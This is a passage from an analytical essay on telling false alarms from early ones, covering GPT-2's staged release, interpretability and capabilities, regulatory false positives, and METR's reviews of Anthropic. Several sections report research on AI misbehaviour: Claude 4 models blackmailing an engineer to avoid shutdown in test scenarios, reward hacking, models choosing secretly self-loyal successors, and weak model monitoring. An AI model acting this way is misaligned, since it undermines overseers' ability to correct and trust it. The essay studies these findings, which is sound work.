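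These are good counterexamples to the claim that secrecy always ruins an institution. But codebreakers get feedback that a small AI safety group lacks. They can tell when they have broken a code, and a large agency employs many specialists who can criticise one another's work. Outsiders still sometimes find flaws that those specialists missed. In the early 1990s the NSA designed the Clipper chip, which was meant to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, examined a device built on the same system and found a way to defeat the part that gave the government access. So secrecy does less damage where people can test their work against something outside their own judgement, and someone who decides never to test an idea also gives up that protection.

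*Secret Innovation* uses a formal model to argue for secrecy on grounds unrelated to danger, namely that it helps risky early research survive. In an invented example, ten projects cost $1 million each and all look hopeless after a year, but one will eventually earn $30 million. A manager who can see the early results and cancels whatever looks hopeless will stop all ten. If the projects stay hidden until they are finished, they cost $10 million and bring in $30 million.

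Secrecy protects the nine bad projects along with the good one, so it helps overall only if enough of the hidden projects are worth finishing. The argument also applies only to the early stages, because nobody can cancel a project too soon once it has ended. Its results can then be opened to criticism. The argument could justify MIRI's decision to begin its main project in private, but not keeping the details private now that MIRI has abandoned it.

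### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Institutions can also let outsiders examine private material without releasing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed, among other dangers, whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting on harmful aims of their own. The public version left some material out, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, read the internal version.

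*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's conclusions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's systems for monitoring its models were weaker than the public evidence suggested.

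The examples were evidence about a company's own safeguards, and nobody had flagged them as ideas too dangerous to spread, so this was not infohazard secrecy. They also made the situation look worse, whereas private evidence that an alarm was false would make it look better. But readers of the public version could not tell whether the missing material would make the situation look better or worse. A general suspicion of secrecy would not have helped them much, because they still would not have known which part of the company's argument to doubt.

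Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. They also described the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they relied on Anthropic's own account of its systems. METR had worked in a similar way in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version.

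Another METR study came closer to the infohazard problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears a race to build powerful AI could sincerely give that reason, since accelerating other developers is a capabilities externality. But a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

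METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the hidden evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was holding the research back. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

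METR also used the same access to check whether Anthropic had missed a warning of its own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check this against the private evidence, but they know that someone who saw it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold.

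A reviewer like this is useful only if it is free to say unwelcome things. Bot Mutiny reported that METR noted its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A research group that asks outsiders to test its flagged ideas would create the same pressure if it invited back only those who agreed the ideas were dangerous.

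## What happened after the warnings about publishing GPT-2 and interpretability research?

People can test a warning about publishing only if the material is published anyway. OpenAI did release its language model GPT-2, and researchers published most of their work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. People also kept writing about dangerous AI after critics warned that such writing might make AI systems dangerous. These warnings date from 2019, 2023 and 2025, so any predicted harm has had some time to appear.

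A quiet period after a warning doesn't prove that the warning was wrong. The warning may have been an *early alarm*, where the danger is real but arrives later than the warning implied or comes from a different system. If a town evacuates on Tuesday for a flood that comes on Friday, nobody can tell on Wednesday whether the alarm was false or early.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening with a page or more of fluent writing, although this often took a few tries and the text sometimes contained errors, such as fires burning under water. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications*, which named four misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training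 code and the data, and released a much smaller version.

OpenAI called this an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could build the same thing, and hoped to give people time to discuss the consequences. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers mostly disliked the decision. Some saw nothing special in the model and thought OpenAI wanted publicity.

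Over the next nine months, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. Models with more parameters tend to write more coherently.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | samples of text from all four sizes, for research on detection |
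| August | 774 million | 50% | a report and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Meanwhile, the company watched websites and forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that some people there talked about misusing GPT-2 but seemed to know little about machine learning. The report attributed this talk, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of GPT-2, so the warning may have created some of the interest in misuse.

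OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model. It added that it couldn't be aware of every threat and that determined people could copy the model without its help. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, are hard to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. A student in Munich decided against publishing his copy after talking to other researchers, while students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

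Some of the evidence gathered during the delay was worrying. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. At Cornell, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from the New York Times. But in a later survey, people found the full model's articles only slightly more credible than those from the model half its size. The full model's scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model's and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model's. The small gain from doubling the model's size made OpenAI more willing to release the full version.

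Only withholding GPT-2, not releasing it, could have been a sign reversal in the strict sense, since nobody built the model to reduce a risk. Vanya Cohen, who helped create the Brown copy, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's tests only partly supported his claim. Its best detector used a different kind of model, which can't easily write text itself. Detectors did need samples from the largest GPT-2 to work well, but OpenAI had published those in May, so the delay probably did little harm to detection research.

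The delay didn't solve the problem of detection either. OpenAI's detector was right about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too inaccurate for it to be used alone. If one message in 100 is synthetic, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both synthetic and human messages, only 16% of the messages it flags are synthetic.

Nobody has documented a wave of GPT-2 propaganda after November 2019. The best-known abuse was a demonstration by Max Weiss, a Harvard student, who used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 fake comments about an Idaho health insurance plan to an American government website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and he then withdrew them. This shows that GPT-2 was good enough for at least one kind of fraud, so the fears had some basis.

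The misuses on OpenAI's list did become common, but with much better models than GPT-2. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 sites filled with AI-written news. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a firm selling influence campaigns had used its model Claude to run over 100 fake political personas on social media and to decide when each should comment, share or like. In June 2025 OpenAI described similar operations that used ChatGPT, most of which reached few real people.

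The warning was therefore early about text generators in general and very probably false about GPT-2. There was perhaps a 90% chance that releasing the full model in February 2019 would have done no serious harm. The remaining doubt is mostly about governments and other skilled groups that OpenAI couldn't monitor. The nine-month delay explains little of the lack of harm, because there was little harm after it ended either.

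The gradual release of GPT-2 may have had more lasting value as practice. OpenAI's Jack Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a less successful attempt at gradual release. Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the model itself leaked 12 days later.

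### Interpretability and the hungry hippos

In 2023, Soares gave a milder warning about interpretability than the one behind MIRI's secrecy. He supported the research, thought it important for the field to grow, and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more powerful. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious capability improvements first. He thought that by then they should be working in private and sharing results with people in other organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He considered it much more important to stop publishing work that directly advances capabilities.

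Others thought the danger was closer. One argued that a good interpretability tool is also a good debugging tool, and that engineers make faster progress when they can see what their systems are doing. A critic asked for one example of a major advance that had depended on interpretability, and wrote that the field had produced almost no capability gains. Two interpretability researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, had meanwhile proposed criteria for deciding what to publish.

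The usual example was H3, a design for language models. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with the words before it. The work grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes about 100 times as much work. H3 builds on state-space models, which instead keep a running summary of the text and update it with each new word. The work in H3 grows roughly as *n* log *n*, where *n* is the length, so 10,000 words take only about 13 times as much work as 1,000. But earlier state-space models were worse at language than transformers.

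Interpretability research helped to explain why. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and her colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier use of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a likely next word.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), by Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, tested models for this ability. Each model read a string of symbols in which a special marker appeared twice, and had to recall what had followed the marker the first time. Attention scored 100%, while two earlier state-space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Guessing would score 5%. A second test used pairs of symbols. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a" again, the model had to output "2". The older designs scored 86% and 78%. The team concluded that these designs had trouble recalling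 what followed a particular event and comparing symbols across a text. They designed H3 to do both, and it scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tests.

In 2023, a writer on AI safety presented H3 as a real case of interpretability helping capabilities, along with Hyena, a later design that built on H3 and whose paper also credited the research on induction heads. The writer thought that neither paper would bring powerful AI much closer and that such designs were unlikely to become state of the art, but the example still made the writer take the danger of publishing more seriously. A commenter noted that few changes to neural network design still help in bigger models, so H3 should hardly change anyone's mind, but added that one change that did could have a very large effect.

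The forecast was right about H3 and Hyena but too pessimistic about the wider family of architectures. By 2025 several companies were releasing strong models that combine a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, three of every four layers use a form of linear attention, which also keeps a running summary, and Alibaba used the same mix in Qwen3.5 in 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models combine attention with state-space layers called Mamba-2. But the Chinese company MiniMax used mostly linear attention in one generation of models and went back to ordinary attention in the next. The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish their designs, so outsiders don't know how far the idea has spread.

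Some of this comes from interpretability research. Dao, who had worked on H3, developed Mamba with Albert Gu in 2023. They simplified H3's basic block and used a test based on induction heads to check the result. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, also cites H3, Hyena and the research on induction heads. But state-space layers for neural networks came before that research, and tests with pairs of symbols are older still. Qwen's layers come mainly from a separate line of work on linear attention. Engineers looking for more efficient models would likely have noticed the models' poor recall anyway, perhaps some months later. Interpretability research probably gave them a clearer diagnosis and a useful test.

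The linguist and AI researcher Christopher Potts gives interpretability more credit for improving models. His paper *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) lists H3 among "many clear cases" where it has done so. Another is an image classifier from 2013, whose designers used a new method to see what a network responds to and got the best results of the time. Potts meant the list as praise, since he wants more researchers to join the field, but it is also evidence against the claim that interpretability has no capabilities externalities.

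Potts was less impressed by the gains in safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internals in detail to do this. Someone who had joined the 2023 discussion complained similarly that interpretability had improved alignment as rarely as it had improved capabilities. This makes it harder to judge whether the research does more good than harm, because even if the harm is small, the benefit may be small too.

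So the objection that interpretability does nothing for capabilities was wrong, but the known gains seem too small to show that publishing interpretability research was a mistake. Soares's warning remains unresolved because it was about what would happen once the field had succeeded, and H3 provides little evidence about that.

### Can writing about bad AI make AI bad?

Language models learn from text that includes films about murderous computers and papers about how AI might deceive people. A model trained on this material might learn that AI systems deceive people, and do the same. People call this "self-fulfilling misalignment". The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI getting out of control. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes critics who said the group shouldn't discuss the danger in case it caused it.

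This warning applies to nearly all public work on AI risk. Many of the people who raised it asked companies to change their training data, and did not want anyone to stop writing. If ordinary text can make AI misbehave, somebody has to tell companies so they can do something about it. Keeping quiet would clearly help only if the training data contained no stories about AI misbehaving, but such stories have been around since at least 1968, when *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out.

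Researchers can test this effect with an experiment, which they couldn't do with the release of GPT-2. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out nearly all discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. They trained two more on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

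The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the questions from articles, but the team wrote none for the questions from textbooks.

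| What the model read | Bad choices, questions from articles | Bad choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories about AI behaving badly had a small effect, and only on situations like those in the stories. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Removing the discussion of AI made a bigger difference, which is the best evidence for the warning. But the filter removed neutral and hopeful writing as well as frightening writing, and no group of worried authors could achieve the same result by not publishing.

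Before releasing models, companies train them further to be helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggested that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But some ways of adding the stories near the end of training left a lasting increase in bad choices. The stories of good AI kept their benefit. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

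These models are small by current standards and answered multiple-choice questions, and the team had the resources to train each version only once. In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

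On the original multiple-choice questions, the results kept the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the model behaved at least as well as the untouched copy after reading either kind of document. On one test, reading about bad AI even worked better than reading about good AI. When the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with tools, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers thought documents of either kind might make misbehaviour a more familiar idea, which later training could build on, but they admitted they had no good explanation.

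Anthropic's experience further supports the warning. In earlier tests with invented scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers blamed internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think that when the model had to act with tools, it fell back on expectations from its earlier training, most likely from science fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training it on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

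That shows good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail, since a fix can work without removing the original cause. Even if Anthropic is right about the cause, it blamed science fiction and a gap in its own safety training more than the work of people worried about AI.

Other experiments suggest that what a model learns from documents may not control what it does. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes start misbehaving in other ways too. The researchers trained a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being a well-behaved AI. The model came to say the same, even under hostile questioning, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Telling models that hacking was acceptable during the training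 in which they learned to hack prevented most of it.

The AI Futures Project reached a similar view in 2025, accepting that self-fulfilling misalignment can happen but arguing that it usually does so only when the text is very prominent in training and little later training counteracts it. Newer experiments mostly support this. Text about AI can affect how AI behaves, at least in small models, but the advice to stop writing about the danger looks like a false alarm, because the effect is modest and companies can offset it cheaply by adding better documents. This is less certain for much larger models and for text that companies add late in training. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that it was still "pretty hypothetical".

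### Telling a false alarm from an early one

Researchers answered much of the question about training data within about a year, because they could train otherwise similar models on different documents and compare them. OpenAI could release GPT-2 only once, so it could not run a similar comparison. It had a partial answer after nine months, but the misuse it had feared took several more years to become common. The effects of interpretability research are the hardest to measure. An idea passes through a chain of papers and engineers, and each engineer might have reached the same result without it. After more than three years, people still disagree about how much interpretability research contributed.

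Until harm appears, someone who gave a warning can always say that it was early. Suppose you give a warning a 50% chance of being right and think that, if it is, the harm is equally likely to start in any of the next ten years. The chance that the warning is right falls to 41% after three years without harm, and to 9% after nine. But this assumes you would notice the harm. If you had only a 50% chance of noticing it, the chance that the warning is right would still be 35% after nine years. If a warning has no time limit, the chance that it is right may never fall much, however long nothing happens.

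GPT-2 did little harm, but it was too weak to test fears about AI-written propaganda. People who dislike a warning make the opposite mistake when they conclude from this that the fears were foolish. The warnings' descriptions of the dangers have generally held up better than their advice. Text generators became tools for propaganda, interpretability helped someone build a better model, and stories about AI can change how a model behaves. None of this shows that OpenAI needed to withhold GPT-2 or that anyone should have stopped writing about AI risk.

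Whether GPT-2 counts as a success or a failure for this kind of warning depends on the claim. OpenAI could have made this easier to judge in February 2019 by predicting, for example, that if it released the full model, researchers would find at least one large propaganda campaign using it within a year. It could also have made a separate prediction, with a later deadline, about the models that followed.

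## What did a review of 88 alleged false alarms in regulation find?

Three warnings are too few to show how often such warnings are wrong. Health and environmental regulators have acted on many more warnings, some of them decades ago. Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to regulate many harmless things. People can check this factual claim against history, unlike Sunstein's (2003) complaint that the principle rules out every option.

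The European Environment Agency first tried to collect examples of false alarms while preparing a 2001 report on early warnings that governments had ignored. The report's editors asked industry representatives for examples but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched for examples themselves for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner later updated the study for the agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

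### How they judged the cases

The team searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm, most of them from four publications.

A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if a regulator suspected a risk and took measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was absent. The team took this phrase from a scale used by the UN's climate panel, on which high confidence starts at 67%. A ban on a chemical that later evidence showed was 60% likely to be harmless would not count.

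To decide what the evidence showed, the team first consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). If there was no recent one, they used reviews by national institutions, or, failing that, research in scientific journals. When experts disagreed, the team usually rejected the claim of a false alarm, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation of the disagreement that supported the claim.

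Only four of the 88 cases passed. The counts below come from Hansen and Tickner's full list.

| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | the evidence shows a danger | 28 | damage to the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | the evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | people raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
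| Too narrow a definition of risk | critics considered one danger and left out others | 7 | nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | acting against one risk may create another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | a regulator acted and the risk was absent | 4 | saccharin |

The alleged false alarms that turned out to be real risks include ozone depletion, global warming, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. This reflects badly on the critics, whose books complaining about false alarms evidently included many real dangers.

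But some of the other categories depend heavily on the definition of a false alarm. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, so the warning was false in the ordinary sense. The review doesn't count it as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of regulators but would be a mistake in a study of warnings, because the fear still led many British parents to refuse the vaccine.

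The study's trade-off cases need similar care. In the late 1970s, American officials considered banning nitrites, which can form cancer-causing substances in the body but also protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. They decided to limit nitrites and require an additive that blocks the harmful reaction, which Hansen and Tickner reasonably call smart management. If a government had banned nitrites and the ban had caused more deaths from botulism than it prevented from cancer, it would have been a sign reversal, but the study still would not have counted it as a false positive. The trade-off cases are the first place to look for actions that backfired.

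Hansen and Tickner also treated two technologies differently. They decided that nuclear power was not a false alarm, partly because critics had looked at accidents and radiation but ignored radioactive waste and cost. They counted food irradiation, which kills germs and pests, as a false alarm by limiting the case to consumers' health, even though they couldn't rule out dangers to workers or from terrorism. Either approach is defensible, but using both makes the study's categories harder to trust.

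### The swine flu that didn't come back

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the Spanish flu, which had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919.

Experts had several reasons to expect the flu strain to return the next winter. New strains typically appeared at a low level late in one flu season and caused an epidemic in the next. According to one theory, dangerous strains returned every 60 or 70 years. According to another, major epidemics came every 11 years. People cited the outbreaks of 1946, 1957 and 1968 as evidence that the next was due in 1977, although an 11-year cycle would have put it in 1979.

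A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues apparently talked it over during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use. President Ford then asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country, saying "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

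There was also evidence against the alarm. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four became ill, with minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The programme went ahead even though the scientists running it knew about the British results.

About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the swine flu vaccine when doctors noticed a rise in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases and six deaths, and the government suspended the programme. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter.

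The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which probably cost another $100 million, including $83 million in compensation. But the episode also led to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome and a national system for tracking disease.

The programme was a sign reversal in terms of lives, because it was meant to prevent deaths but caused some, and there was no epidemic for it to stop. Still, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew. A rough calculation supports them. The 1968 pandemic cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending about $224 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 11%, without counting any lives saved. Storing the vaccine might have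 been better still.

The other three mistakes had little in common with this one. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later agreed that it does not affect people the same way. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest again. The fungus returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s, by which time a WHO review had found such food safe at ordinary doses.

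### Cox's objection

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, called testing precaution against history an "excellent idea" but thought the team had done it badly. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argued that their criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" although nobody had shown any harm. The reasons they accepted included that a company had contaminated its own product (presumably the benzene in Perrier water) and that scientists knew of no safe level of exposure. They also treated reported statistical links between a substance and a disease as if the substance were known to cause the disease.

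Cox's most serious example concerns cautious assumptions. Regulators often assume the worst, for instance that children will swallow contaminated soil, because they would rather overestimate a danger than miss one. Cox objected that the team treated such assumptions as evidence that the danger from dioxin, a toxic pollutant, was real. If those assumptions count as evidence, hardly any precaution will look mistaken.

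The team replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. In the later update, Hansen and Tickner accepted that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but said they had made their criteria as transparent as possible so that others could repeat the work. They added that with so many cases, they were confident of the main result. Transparency is a merit, but it doesn't answer Cox's objection. Having many cases reduces the effect of random mistakes. It wouldn't correct the mistake Cox described, which always skews the result in the same direction.

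The definition also leaves out real but minor risks, even though Hansen and colleagues set out to examine the fear that precaution leads to "over-regulation of minor risks" as well as to regulation of risks that don't exist. They classified acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged certain sensitive forests in the eastern United States, although most forests were not known to have suffered. The damage is good evidence that the danger existed, but it doesn't show whether any particular limit on pollution was worth its cost.

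### Why 4 in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

Of the 88 accusations that an alarm was false, 4 (about 5%) held up under the team's criteria. That share measures how reliable the critics were. It can't be used to estimate how often regulators are wrong, because the 88 cases are not a sample of regulators' decisions.

The team would have needed a list of all precautionary measures, including those nobody complained about, to calculate their precision. If governments had taken 1,000 measures and the four accepted cases were the only false alarms, 99.6% of the measures would have addressed a real danger. If critics had noticed only one in every 50 false alarms, there would have been 200, and the precision would fall to 80%. The false-alarm rate is even harder to calculate, because it requires a count of the harmless products and activities that regulators left alone.

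The critics who drew up the list were writing for the public and picked well-known scares. They might have left out more obscure false alarms, such as an unnecessary limit on a little-known industrial chemical. So although a critics' list ought to be full of false alarms, finding only four on it isn't persuasive evidence that there are few overall.

Blair, Saracci and colleagues (2009), in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, used a coin to illustrate the problem. If you repeatedly toss a coin 100 times, heads will outnumber tails in about half of the runs, but those runs alone don't show that the coin favours heads. They were defending research on the causes of disease against critics who had listed a few of its false positives. The same argument counts against Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed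 dangers. The case studies they cite from the 2001 report on the harm from failing to act were all missed dangers, so they can't show how common missed dangers are compared with false alarms.

Matthias Greiner of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment gives another reason to doubt the 5%. In *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen* (2023), he treated risk assessment like a medical test and considered a hypothetical one that detects 99% of real risks and wrongly flags 20% of harmless things. About 45% of its alarms are false if a fifth of the things tested are dangerous, and 17% are false if half are. The figure falls to 5% only if about four-fifths of the things tested are dangerous. He noted that the true share of false positives could be much higher than the study suggests.

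Even if the figure is correct for past regulators, it might not apply to more cautious ones. Hansen and Tickner themselves wrote that courts, cost-benefit rules and slow procedures make it hard for American and European agencies to act on weak evidence. Critics of the precautionary principle worry about what would happen if governments acted on such evidence much more often.

A less selective sample gives a very different result. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. Edward Lawless had earlier selected them as controversies, not as suspected false alarms. Mazur judged 18 of them valid, a precision of 58%. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were valid more often than those from officials or campaigners. Heavily publicised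 warnings were no more or less likely to be valid.

This is closer to what we need to study warning signs, but it isn't a complete record. Lawless's team found more than 200 episodes and picked a few dozen without strict rules, hoping they were representative. The sample also omits dangers that nobody warned about, so we can't use it to calculate a hit rate.

### From 4 to 47

Hansen and colleagues were right to keep an "undecided" category. Without it they would have had to guess at 32 cases, more than a third of the total. Many disputes about AI safety research would belong there too, including the one over interpretability. But in the final count they treated an undecided case as "not a false positive", which makes the total look more certain than it is. The same 88 cases can support very different totals:

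| Cases counted as false alarms | Number | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|---|
| The four that the team accepted | 4 | 5% |
| Those four and half of the undecided cases | 20 | 23% |
| Those four and all the undecided cases | 36 | 41% |
| All of these and the unregulated alarms | 47 | 53% |

The last row is certainly too high, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections, and some of the undecided dangers are probably real. The first row is probably too low. Cox would also move some cases out of the "real" category, which none of the rows allow for. The first row alone shows little about how much the answer depends on the criteria.

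The team also developed their categories for rejected cases after analysing all 88. This is a natural way to explore a subject that nobody has sorted before, but it lets researchers shape a category around the cases they want to put in it, even without meaning to. If the team had first written a rule for activities with several possible dangers, they would have had to apply it to both nuclear power and food irradiation.

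## How could hit rates be estimated from past AI safety cases?

Nobody seems to have published a hit rate for any warning sign of backfire in AI safety. The closest thing is Sempere's (2021) review of small grants, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He looked up what had become of projects that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with AI and other long-term risks, had supported at least two years earlier, and rated 23 of them. Eleven had done as well as expected or better, six had done worse, and he found very little information on the other six. He had no category for projects that had made things worse, so his results don't show whether any of the 23 backfired.

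Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor its larger donors had already done a review like this. One reason may be that it's unpleasant. He published only two of his assessments because a poor rating could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk, and some of his ratings might be wrong. A list of people whose work had supposedly made the world more dangerous would be even harder to publish.

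### Five steps

Estimating a hit rate would take a more elaborate version of Sempere's exercise:

1. List actions from a source that nobody compiled with backfire in mind, such as a grant database or a yearly review of the field.
2. Write down the warning signs, with rules for what counts as a "yes", before looking at any of the cases.
3. Ask raters who don't know how the actions turned out to apply the signs, using only documents written before the outcome.
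4. Ask other raters, who haven't seen the flags, for the probability that each action reversed. Everyone must use the same definition of the outcome and the same period, such as five years.
5. Fill in the two-by-two table of flags and reversals.

One suitable source for the first step is the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a list of 21 grants worth $875,150. The fund gave its reasons for the grants at the time, so the results can't have influenced them. But fund managers who have just approved a grant will tend to stress its benefits, so raters should also see the original applications if they can. Grant lists also leave out most of the work AI companies do themselves. To cover that, someone could take every safety project the companies announced in a given year.

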